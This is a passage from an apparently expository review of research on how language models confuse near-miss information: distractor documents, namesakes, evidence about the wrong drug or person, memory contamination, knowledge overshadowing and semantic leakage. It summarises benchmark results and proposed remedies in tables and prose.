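Gpt-5-mini scored 3.0 points lower with two similar documents added than with two random ones, and 4.1 points lower with four (8 and 11 questions out of 270). Pooling the two sizes gives a p-value of 0.016, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the topic made no difference. The other two models showed no consistent pattern. Gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better with four similar documents than with four random ones, and grok-4.3 did slightly better with two similar ones. The average gap over all six comparisons is 1.4 points.

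Luo and colleagues based their main claim on gpt-5-mini because its scores varied most between conditions, and choosing a model this way makes the p-value look stronger than it is. Multiplying it by three, a standard correction for testing three models, gives 0.048. They also ran each test only once, and the similar documents contained about 11% more characters than the random ones with two documents and 6% more with four. But a few random documents may have been on topic by chance, which would make the measured gap too small. Luo and colleagues call the result directional, which seems right.

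### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference is in what each study compares. The 6 to 11 points in *The Distracting Effect* are relative to the gold passage alone, whereas *MUDDLE* compares similar documents with random ones. The closest equivalent in the earlier study is the gap between hard and weak distractors, which is 4.9 to 8.2 points. This is still larger than the gaps in *MUDDLE*, and there are at least three likely reasons:

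- **Newer models.** Amiraz and colleagues tested open-weight models from 2024. Luo and colleagues tested newer ones and set two of them to reason before answering.
- **Selection.** Amiraz and colleagues picked hard passages because they misled models. Luo and colleagues picked documents for their topic, and a report on the same topic may contain nothing that looks like an answer to the question.
- **Passages and documents.** A hard passage made up about half of the retrieved text in the first study. In the second, the model received whole documents under separate headings. A whole document usually includes the title and names that chunking can remove, so a model has a better chance of noticing that it is the wrong one.

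Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Do random passages help?

In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) distinguished between passages that are close to the question and unrelated passages. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse is close but wrong.

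With the gold passage alone, Llama 2 answered 56.4% of the questions correctly. Adding one similar but wrong passage reduced this to 42.8%, and adding one random passage reduced it to 48.6%. But with 14 random passages, and the gold passage placed next to the question, accuracy rose to 58.6%. In a more realistic test with four retrieved passages, adding random text raised accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms, from about 19% to 25%. Strings of random words also raised accuracy.

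Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results and traced much of the benefit of adding random passages to the test format. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, didn't use the chat format that the models were trained on, and cut every reply off after 15 tokens. Under these conditions, Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone, because it mostly produced blanks and repeated parts of the instruction. With 12 random passages added, it scored 68.7%. The random text had changed the form of the replies, which made the model appear to read better.

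Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, a clearer instruction and a limit of 100 tokens. Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages. Across five models, the random passages lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a differently worded instruction, they raised Qwen2.5's score by about 2 points but didn't improve the other models' scores. Random passages therefore seem to do little harm in short prompts, and there is no good reason to add them on purpose.

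The harm from similar passages also appeared in the reproduction, but only in the original format. The follow-up experiments used only random passages, so the 2024 figures may overstate how much damage similar passages do.

### Longer prompts

A modern system may give a model hundreds of passages at once. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, kept the length of the prompt fixed and varied the share of hard distractors, which they defined as passages on the right topic without the answer. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B when all the distractors were random or all were hard:

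| Benchmark | 4,000 tokens, random | 4,000 tokens, hard | 128,000 tokens, random | 128,000 tokens, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| TriviaQA | 97.5% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 77.0% |
| PopQA | 96.0% | 89.0% | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| HotpotQA | 80.0% | 67.0% | 49.0% | 48.0% |

On the first three benchmarks, the gap is much wider in long prompts. HotpotQA is different because its questions require facts from more than one passage, and a long prompt full of random text already reduces accuracy to about half.

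In long prompts, most of the loss came from the first few hard distractors. On Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, replacing 10% of the random passages with hard ones reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 66.0%. Replacing the other 90% as well lowered it only to 62.5%.

Gao and colleagues explain this through *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so passages compete for them. If p is the share of hard distractors, the weight on the gold passage is approximately:

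w(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the total pull of the distractors, relative to the gold passage, if they were all easy to ignore, and b is their pull if they were all hard to ignore. The pull of the question and instructions is c. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that look up information, b was about 340 times a. If 10% of the distractors are hard, their pull is 0.1 × 340a = 34a, compared with 0.9a for the easy 90%. The hard ones therefore account for about 97% of the distractors' total pull, so making more of the distractors hard can raise that share only slightly.

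The factor of 340 comes from a comparison with filler sentences such as "The grass is green", so it probably overstates the contrast with random Wikipedia passages. Attention may not be the whole explanation. When Gao and colleagues adjusted the model to concentrate its attention on the highest-scoring tokens, accuracy fell. They suggest the change disrupted what the model had learned in training.

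Length alone doesn't explain the size of these losses. The prompts in *MUDDLE* were also long, typically more than 250,000 characters once distractors were added, but they contained at most four wrong documents. A 128,000-token prompt in the other study contained around a thousand separate passages.

### Larger models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the leading models of 2025. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, adds random or similar material to existing tests. The table shows results for three of the models on two tests that require combining facts from several documents.

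| Model | Test | No distractors | Random | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MultihopRAG | 84.0% | 81.0% | 33.0% |
| | MuSiQue | 87.3% | 85.0% | 37.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | MultihopRAG | 77.0% | 74.0% | 72.4% |
| | MuSiQue | 85.0% | 74.0% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MultihopRAG | 70.0% | 41.0% | 63.3% |
| | MuSiQue | 80.0% | 69.0% | 67.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best scores without distractors and lost about 50 points on both tests when the added material was similar. Gpt-oss-120b lost only 4.6 points on MultihopRAG. On the same test, DeepSeek-R1 did much worse with random documents than with similar ones.

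Such large differences between capable models suggest that something besides similarity affected the scores. The random and similar documents came from different sources, so they may also differ in length and style. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For Qwen3-30B on MultihopRAG with similar documents, one table gives 28.0% and another gives 61.0%, both without extra training. The results are therefore more reliable as evidence that a strong model can fail badly than as an estimate of how much a similar document usually lowers scores.

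Lee and colleagues also grouped questions by how similar the distractor's embedding was to the question's. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer distractors didn't produce longer reasoning, which suggests that the extra reasoning was about material that looked relevant.

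## How do facts about one person, drug or company get attached to another?

A near miss can share a topic or a name with the right source. Someone who searches for the date of "ACL 2024" may get one page about a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics and another about the Austin City Limits music festival. Both dates are correct, but the model has to match each one to its event.

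### Namesakes in the same prompt

The ACL example comes from *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024), a test of whether models can keep namesakes apart. The researchers started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles that could go by the same name, and split those articles into 100-word passages. For each name, they looked for two passages about different namesakes that shared four to nine consecutive words. A shorter match suggested that the passages covered different subjects, and a longer one suggested that they were nearly identical.

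GPT-4 wrote an initial set of questions that the two passages answer differently, and Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on that set, wrote the rest. The researchers then searched for other namesakes with an answer to the same question. The resulting test had 36,098 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. The researchers found faults in 6 of the 100 questions they checked by hand.

One question asks in which state Judge Day was born. There are three Judge Days: Charles Bernard Day from Alabama, Edward William Day from Rhode Island and William Louis Day from Ohio. Lee, Ye and Choi sort responses into five types:

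- **Complete:** all three birthplaces, each with the right judge's full name
- **Partial:** one or two birthplaces, with the right full names
- **Ambiguous:** one birthplace, without saying which Judge Day it belongs to
- **Merged:** several birthplaces without the names that separate them, as if one Judge Day had been born in three states
- **No answer**

They gave each model only passages that contained a valid answer. These are the results without worked examples in the prompt:

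| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 41.9% | 4.4% | 18.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 47.4% | 18.9% | 20.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 25.0% | 12.0% | 21.0% | 3.1% |

GPT-4 gave the most complete answers but merged different people as often as Llama 2 7B did. Llama 2 7B, for example, combined two senators named Grundy into one man who served in the 1830s and again from 1929 to 1930.

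Chunking can't explain these errors, because every passage in the prompt followed its article's full title, such as "Felix Grundy". The models could also read the passages well enough one at a time. When the prompt included a single passage, their responses contained on average 77% to 86% of the words in the right answer, compared with 39% to 63% when it included passages about several namesakes.

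The automatic rule also counts a response as merged if it names one judge correctly and then adds another judge's birthplace without naming the second judge. Some of these responses confuse the reader but don't claim that the two judges are the same person.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's share of complete answers to 58.6% and cut its share of merged answers to 12.8%. The other four models gave merged answers about as often as before.

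In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran 1,000 of these questions on later models. With all the passages in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave every valid answer in 54.2% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B in 41.2%. The researchers checked responses for the answers but not for the names that go with them, so a response that listed all three states for one Judge Day would pass. The scores are therefore better evidence of how often models leave out a namesake than of how often they merge two.

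The number of documents about each namesake also affects accuracy. In a separate test with two namesakes and Llama 3.3 70B, the team kept one document about the first and raised the number about the second from one to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to give only the better-documented answer. Giving each document to a separate copy of the model and then combining the replies reduced this loss. It also raised scores on the 1,000 questions to 58.2% for Llama, 63.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 52.7% for Qwen.

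### Details that tell namesakes apart

When two people have the same name, better name matching can't tell them apart. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark of people in sources on the Mongol world, includes five pairs of different people with identical names. Five models wrongly matched all five pairs when they had only the names. They made none of these errors when they also had context from the historical sources, such as dates, family ties and political setting. Five pairs are too few for a reliable error rate.

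A search agent can use the same kind of detail to filter its sources. The *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes a search for Christos P. Panagopoulos, a Greek diplomat without a Wikipedia article. A general search for his name mainly brought up a physicist. The agent ran 20 rounds of searches and checked the 245 results against the diplomat's middle initial, birthplace, legal education and career dates. It kept 25 sources, none about the physicist, and every claim the evaluators checked in the finished biography was correct. This is a single successful case, and an agent would have fewer details to check sources against for a person with a thinner public record.

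*mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that turns an expert's published work into instructions for AI agents. Before collecting any of that work, the tool runs one web search and uses a model to check whether the expert's name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or the program stops if there is no user to ask.

### Acting on the wrong person's record

A mix-up can do more damage when the system can change records as well as answer questions. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with requests such as one to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which assumes there is only one, when two reservations were in that name.

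Two sets describe what the agent knows about the assumption that only one reservation matches. Let σ be the set of situations that fit everything the agent has observed, and φ the set of situations in which only one reservation matches. The assumption is settled if σ lies inside φ, refuted if the two sets don't overlap, and open otherwise. An agent that sees one reservation and the line "total_matches: 2" can refute the assumption, even though it hasn't seen the second reservation. It should then open the other record or ask the user.

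The table shows how often agents went ahead with an irreversible action across 16 kinds of request. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| First of two matches, with no warning | 79% | 93–100% |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
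| First of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search count included the second record, the newest models always opened it and then never acted. More reasoning had a similar effect on an older model, gpt-oss-120b. When Zhao and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from under 10% to over 90%, and it acted in fewer than 5% of runs.

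But the newest models still acted almost every time when the search hid the second match. No agent could do better without asking more questions in ordinary cases too, because the two situations look the same to it. Zhao and colleagues prove a simple bound:

|P(act | one match) − P(act | two matches)| ≤ TV

Here P is the probability that the agent acts before asking the user. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of possible tool results. If the search returns the same thing in both situations, TV is zero, and the agent must act equally often in both. A more cautious prompt can't change that, because it would also make the agent act less often when only one record exists, by the same amount.

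Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postal code to tau-bench, a standard test of customer-service agents. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup required the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the second customer. This works only if the user knows the street on file and gives it truthfully.

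### Real evidence about the wrong drug

A model can confuse the evidence for two drugs even if their names aren't similar. Suppose a doctor asks how well drug X treats a disease, and the search returns a trial of drug Y for the same disease. The model outputs that 40% of patients on drug X improved, and cites the trial. The citation is real and the trial reports 40%, so a check that only looks for each claim in the documents can pass the answer.

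In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) use the title phrase for answers that present evidence about one entity as evidence about the entity in the question. The term describes how the answer looks to a reader or an automatic check, and doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive.

Their benchmark has a factorial design, varying several conditions in combination to separate the effect of each. Under the most adversarial conditions, rates of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% across 13 models. Models with extra medical or biomedical training had rates of up to 86.7%, though that is the highest rate for any of these models and doesn't show what is typical of medical models. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. Such training might make a model more fluent in clinical evidence without making it more careful about which drug the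 evidence concerns.

Caruzzo and colleagues then removed the entity-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. Deceptive grounding disappeared, but all the remaining failures were confabulations, in which a model made up evidence instead of using evidence about another drug. This suggests that the models would have answered either way, and that the documents affected which kind of wrong answer they gave. Filtering out evidence about other drugs would therefore not be enough unless the model also learned to abstain. It could still help, because invented evidence is easier to catch by checking the answer against the documents.

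Adversarial tests are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Caruzzo and colleagues measured a deployed RAG system on 740 drug-disease pairs and found deceptive grounding in 7.8% of cases, rising to 13.6% for recently approved drugs. A likely reason is that a new drug has fewer documents of its own, so a search on the disease returns more about older treatments.

*Entity-attribution verification* is meant to find these errors by checking whether the cited evidence applies to the entity in the question. In the example above, it would check whether the trial tested drug X, not just whether the source contains the 40% figure. Caruzzo and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no existing evaluation framework included this check.

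They report a precision of 97.0% and a recall of 98.7% against human labels. A rate of 7.8% means about 58 faulty answers in 740. With that recall, the check would catch 0.987 × 58, or about 57 of them. Since these make up 97.0% of everything it flags, it would flag about 57 / 0.97 = 59 answers in total:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the wrong drug | 57 | 1 | 58 |
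| Other answers | 2 | 680 | 682 |
| Total | 59 | 681 | 740 |

A reviewer would have to read 59 answers instead of 740, and about one faulty answer would get through. The other 680 unread answers could still be wrong in ways this check doesn't cover.

This estimate assumes that precision stays at 97.0% when 7.8% of answers are faulty. Precision falls as faults become rarer, because there are more sound answers to flag by mistake. If the 97.0% applied to a set in which half the answers were faulty, the check would wrongly flag about 3% of sound answers, or about 21 of the 682 here, and precision would fall to 73%. The check would still be useful, but about a quarter of its warnings would be false.

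Evidence about the right gene can also fail to fit the patient, because some mutations make a tumour resistant to a drug while others in the same gene make the drug more effective. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) tested whether models endorse drugs in cases of known resistance. Without added evidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the drug in 44.6% of cases. That rate rose to 52.6% when the prompt included a statement linking the same gene to a good response, and fell to 18.3% when it included the correct statement about resistance instead.

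The seven hosted models in this test endorsed the drug in 6.1% to 23.1% of resistance cases even when they had the correct statement. Most of these endorsements were hedged, and models gave an unqualified recommendation in at most 3.5% of cases. *What's in a Name?* found that a model can also transfer facts between drugs without any document, for instance by guessing from the ending of a drug's name.

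### When an assistant remembers the wrong thing

An assistant with long-term memory saves notes from past conversations and searches them later, so it can retrieve near misses that it wrote itself. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three notes about headaches. One records that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, another that a friend of the user took it for a headache and felt better, and the third is a rule to suggest common painkillers for headaches.

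When a user with a headache asks about ibuprofen, a search by topic may rank a friend's experience with the drug and a general rule about it above a warning about asthma. The assistant then treats what worked for the friend as advice for the user, which could be dangerous if the user has asthma.

Ha and colleagues call this *heterogeneous memory contamination*. It happens when a system mixes three types of memory that should play different roles: *semantic* memories are stable facts, *episodic* ones are events, and *procedural* ones are rules for how to behave. The team sorted the possible errors by stage:

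| Stage | Error types |
|---|---|
| Writing | Missing, distorted or outdated notes; invented notes; weak inferences stored as facts |
| Retrieval | The right note missed or ranked too low; notes with too much or too little detail; contradictory or distracting notes; notes on the topic that lack the answer; conclusions stretched beyond partial evidence |
| Composition | Mistakes about time; failure to combine facts; misread or overgeneralised notes; trained knowledge used instead of notes; invented reasoning; failure to recognise that the answer is missing |

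An analysis of 300 wrong answers from existing memory systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, traced each error to the earliest stage that failed. When the conversation contained the right answer, 63.8% of errors began at retrieval. When it didn't and the system should have abstained, 97.7% began when the system wrote to memory. Later stages may also have failed in the same answer.

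Not all of these errors are contamination. In a separate analysis, Ha and colleagues found interference between types of memory in 55.6% of errors on answerable questions and 66.6% of errors on unanswerable ones. GPT-5.2 assigned the detailed error types, and human reviewers agreed with 93% of its labels.

MemGuard, the proposed remedy, splits each conversation into small notes, gives each note a single type, and checks again for anything it missed. It stores the three types separately and compares a new note only with others of the same type, so a story about a friend can't overwrite a medical warning. Labelled links connect related notes across the stores.

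When a question comes in, a model estimates how useful each type of memory will be and divides the search results accordingly. If the limit is 20 notes and the weights are 0.6 for facts, 0.3 for events and 0.1 for rules, the system retrieves 12 facts, 6 events and 2 rules. It then follows the links from these notes to others, and ranks the combined entries by:

score = similarity to the question × 0.85^(d − 1)

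Here d is the number of links between the two notes. A note one link away keeps its full similarity score, and a note two links away keeps 85% of it. In the ibuprofen example, a link could bring in the asthma warning even if the first search missed it.

On HaluMem, a benchmark of errors in memory systems, MemGuard scored 89.5% for avoiding unsupported notes, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier system. But MemGuard used GPT-4.1 mini, while the others used GPT-4o. When Ha and colleagues ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, it scored 74.5%, which cuts its lead by more than half.

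Cleaner notes also didn't lead to the best answers. MemGuard answered 59.5% of HaluMem's questions correctly, while an earlier system, MemOS, answered 67.2%. Ha and colleagues point out that their method controls what enters and leaves the memory, not how the model uses it.

MemGuard was better at abstaining than A-Mem, another memory system. It scored 89.5% on LoCoMo questions that the conversation couldn't answer, compared with 68.8% for A-Mem. Its overall LoCoMo score was close to MemOS's, 75.5% against 75.8%, but this comparison favours MemGuard because its average includes the unanswerable questions, on which it did best, and the MemOS average leaves them out.

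Separate stores were not enough by themselves. On PerLTQA, another memory benchmark, a single shared store was 76.3% accurate. Splitting it into three reduced accuracy to 69.7%, probably because the evidence for an answer was now scattered. Dividing the search between the types raised accuracy to 74.2%, and adding the links raised it to 79.4%, above the shared store. These steps take time, and MemGuard needs 17.8 seconds on average to add ten notes, compared with about 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

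Sorting notes by type also doesn't separate facts about different people. A friend's allergy and the user's allergy are both stable facts, so MemGuard would put them in the same store. Each note has a title, details, a type and a date, but no field for the person it concerns. If the text of the note leaves out the friend's name, the system could apply the friend's allergy to the user.

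## Why do models mix neighbouring ideas when nothing has been retrieved?

A model can attribute facts about one subject to another even when its prompt contains no documents. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", a paper by Yi Tay and others, it named Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. No search step had supplied the wrong paper, so the near miss came from the model's training.

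### Common facts that hide rare ones

The DeepSeek example comes from research on *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one that shares some of its wording. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced the term in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). When they asked OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, because the words "AI scientists" outweighed "female".

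A follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, defines the effect more precisely. It starts with two sets of true statements that share some words, one set much more frequent than the other. One of the paper's examples is a pair of greetings:

| | Frequent statement | Rare statement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared word | Happy | Happy |
| Distinguishing word | New | Groundhog |
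| Right continuation | Year | Day |

Overshadowing happens when the model continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Both training statements were true, but the combination is false. The measure is the *relative hallucination rate*:

R = P(frequent answer | rare question) / P(frequent answer | frequent question)

If a model continues "Happy New" with "Year" 80% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 60% of the time, R is 60 / 80, or 75%. Dividing by the first rate corrects for models that haven't learned the frequent fact.

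Zhang and colleagues related R to three quantities. Relative popularity, P, is the number of frequent statements divided by the number of rare ones. Relative length, L, is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. Model size, S, is the number of parameters. The model completed the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". In that prompt, the distinguishing word "singer" is one token and the shared words are six tokens, so L is (6 + 1) / 1 = 7.

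To control these quantities, the team trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, with popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where the fitted lines reach zero. Going from a ratio of 1:1 to 10:1 adds as many percentage points to the error rate as going from 10:1 to 100:1. The lines must flatten eventually because the rate can't exceed 100%, which Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had already reached at a ratio of 100:1 in the 2024 experiments on random tokens. The team varied one quantity at a time, so the law consists of three separate formulas and doesn't give the error rate when all three quantities change together.

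The proposed explanation is that models over-generalise. A model that has learned a common pattern treats a rare case as another instance of it, and a short distinguishing word has little influence compared with the rest of the prompt. GPT-4o gave a 0% chance that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box would be alive when the box was opened. It answered 50%, the answer to the usual thought experiment, when the question described the box and its contents at greater length.

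### Predicting and reducing the errors

Zhang and colleagues next used the lines fitted to random tokens to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, which for a true rate of 50% would mean predicting about 46% or 54%. This worked because the researchers had set the ratios themselves. In a real training corpus, the same fact appears in many wordings, and nobody can count them all exactly.

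Their remedy, CoDA, changes how the model chooses its next token and needs no extra training:

1. Mask different parts of the prompt in turn and compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without each part. If removing "African" from a question about a famous African researcher in machine learning barely changes the probabilities, the rest of the question is probably overshadowing that word.
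2. Keep only plausible candidates, meaning tokens with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability.
3. Score each candidate by log P(candidate | full prompt) − log P(candidate | masked prompt), and choose the highest. A candidate that is plausible only with the full prompt gets a slightly different score, because it has no matching value to subtract.

With invented probabilities, and whole names instead of tokens, the scores might look like this:

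| Candidate | With "African" | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| An African researcher | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.61 |

Bengio is the more probable answer, but the word "African" makes him less likely and the other candidate five times as likely. This technique of subtracting one set of predictions from another is called *contrastive decoding*. The table compares CoDA with the usual method of always choosing the most probable token:

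| Test | Llama 2 7B, usual | Llama 2 7B, CoDA | Mistral 7B, usual | Mistral 7B, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Documents with a swapped answer | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Overshadowed facts about time | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| Overshadowed random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |

The gains are large, but both models still failed most questions on three of the four tests. CoDA also needs the model's token probabilities and an extra run for each part it masks.

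### Does a larger model do worse?

According to the law, overshadowing grows with model size. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, found a more complicated pattern by measuring overshadowing after each pass through the training data. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, again on random tokens. The error rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. It rose sooner in larger models but also fell faster.

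They explain this in terms of the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. At first, frequent statements account for most of the loss, so training mainly improves the model's predictions of those. Once the model has learned them, rare statements make up a larger share of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the errors on them. Comparing model sizes can therefore give different results at different stages of training.

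Commercial models may still have this problem. Recovery took longer with larger datasets, which contained more distinct rare facts, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the size and variety of real training data prolong the effect.

### Choosing between two scientists

Newer models still make errors of this kind. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For instance, a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

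The models had no web access. They received either the two names alone or the names with a profile of each scientist. Hu and colleagues also asked the models separately about the decisive facts, to see whether they could state them.

| Model | Reasoning | Errors, names only | Errors, with profiles | Share of names-only errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
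| | high | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| | on | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
| | high | 3.2% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| | high | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

In many of these errors, the model could state both facts when asked about each separately but didn't use them to choose. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

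Fame doesn't explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, yet all eight settings had lower error rates on those questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning chose wrongly in 17.4% of them, compared with 34.2% of the rest. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that about 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers name something more popular than the right answer, but without a baseline that range isn't strong evidence that models favour popular names.

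In the overshadowing law, popularity has a narrower meaning: how often training data pairs particular words with a particular answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that such associations, for example between a scientist and an award or institution, cause the errors. They couldn't test this because the companies don't publish their training data.

### From yellow to school buses

Overshadowing leads to a plainly wrong answer, but a related effect appears in open-ended text, where no single answer is right. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it continued with "school bus driver". They call it *semantic leakage* when a word in the prompt influences the output more than its relevance justifies. The literal meaning of an idiom can also leak. After a sentence about a woman who "got cold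 feet" before speaking, GPT-4o continued the story with an injured ankle.

Gonen and colleagues wrote 109 such prompts and paired each with a control that leaves out the irrelevant concept, such as "He works as a". They then measured which of the two outputs was closer in meaning to the concept, which is "yellow" in this example. A pair scores 1 if the output from the full prompt is closer, 0 if the control output is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The *leak-rate* is the average score. Without leakage, either output is equally likely to be closer, so the expected rate is 50%.

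All 13 GPT and Llama models had rates above 50%, from 61% to 86% depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Llama models trained to follow instructions mostly leaked more than their base versions. If leakage always makes the output closer to the concept, and the other outputs split evenly, then a rate of 75% means that half of the outputs leak, not three-quarters, because 50% + (50% / 2) = 75%.

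The measure can also count reasonable text as leakage. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) describes a model that continued a story about a house painted green by mentioning the "green house", which is a normal way to refer back to it. Smilga found that the smallest of four Qwen2.5 models generally leaked least, but partly because it ignored the context. For example, it wrote that the woman in the story saw a tree in the yard, whatever colour the house was. The larger models varied the text more, and some of that variation was leakage.

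### Someone else's koalas

One possible explanation for leakage is that the model builds a profile of the person. Someone who loves yellow might, after all, enjoy driving a school bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by attaching the concept to a different person. They put 246 concept prompts into three configurations, for a total of 738:

| Configuration | Example |
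|---|---|
| Same person, with pronouns | He likes koalas. His favorite food is |
| Same person, with a name | Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is |
| Different people | Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is |

All nine models still had leak rates above 50% when the koalas belonged to Henry and the question was about Michael. Four of them leaked more in this case than when both sentences were about the same person.

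This shows that leakage doesn't depend on building a profile of one person, since Henry's tastes are no evidence about Michael's. Mentioning the concept in the prompt is enough. Profile-building could still contribute in the other five models. The prompts are also very short, and neighbouring sentences in ordinary writing are usually related, so a food connected with koalas may be a reasonable continuation.

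The same effect can produce stereotyped answers. When the prompt was "Someone was walking down the street", the models gave the person's gender as female in 14.2% of responses. When the person walked past something stereotypically female, such as a cosmetics store, the share rose to 34.8%. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, the effect of walking past was 73% as large as the effect of taking part, for instance by shopping in the store.

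Eight of the nine models were small open-weight ones, but leakage also occurs in larger and newer systems. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in a story. But a model that then read two stories could often pick the one written with a given secret. It was right 78.1% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79.3% for Llama 4 Maverick, where chance is 50%. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

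The secret still affected the stories when the instructions were stronger. When Holtzman and West told Opus to avoid all themes associated with the secret, the reader's accuracy fell to 25.0%, well below chance, because the stories had moved so far from the secret that the reader usually picked the other option. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives too fast. Short jokes didn't leak the secret, mainly because models told the same few jokes whatever it was.

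Emotional tone can leak too. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) describes how irrelevant emotional content in a prompt shifts the mood of the output.

### What a drug's name gives away

Part of a word can have a similar influence. Many drug names have standard endings that indicate their class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. *What's in a Name?*, the study that found real drugs' facts in answers about fictitious ones, also measured how much models rely on these endings. The researchers replaced the beginning of a real name, its ending or both, and recorded the probability that the model gave to the right drug class. The probabilities below are made up to illustrate the calculation:

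| Name | Beginning | Ending | Probability of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ampicillin | real | real | 0.9 |
| dimicillin | invented | real | 0.7 |
| ampiglimto | real | invented | 0.2 |
| dimiglimto | invented | invented | 0.1 |

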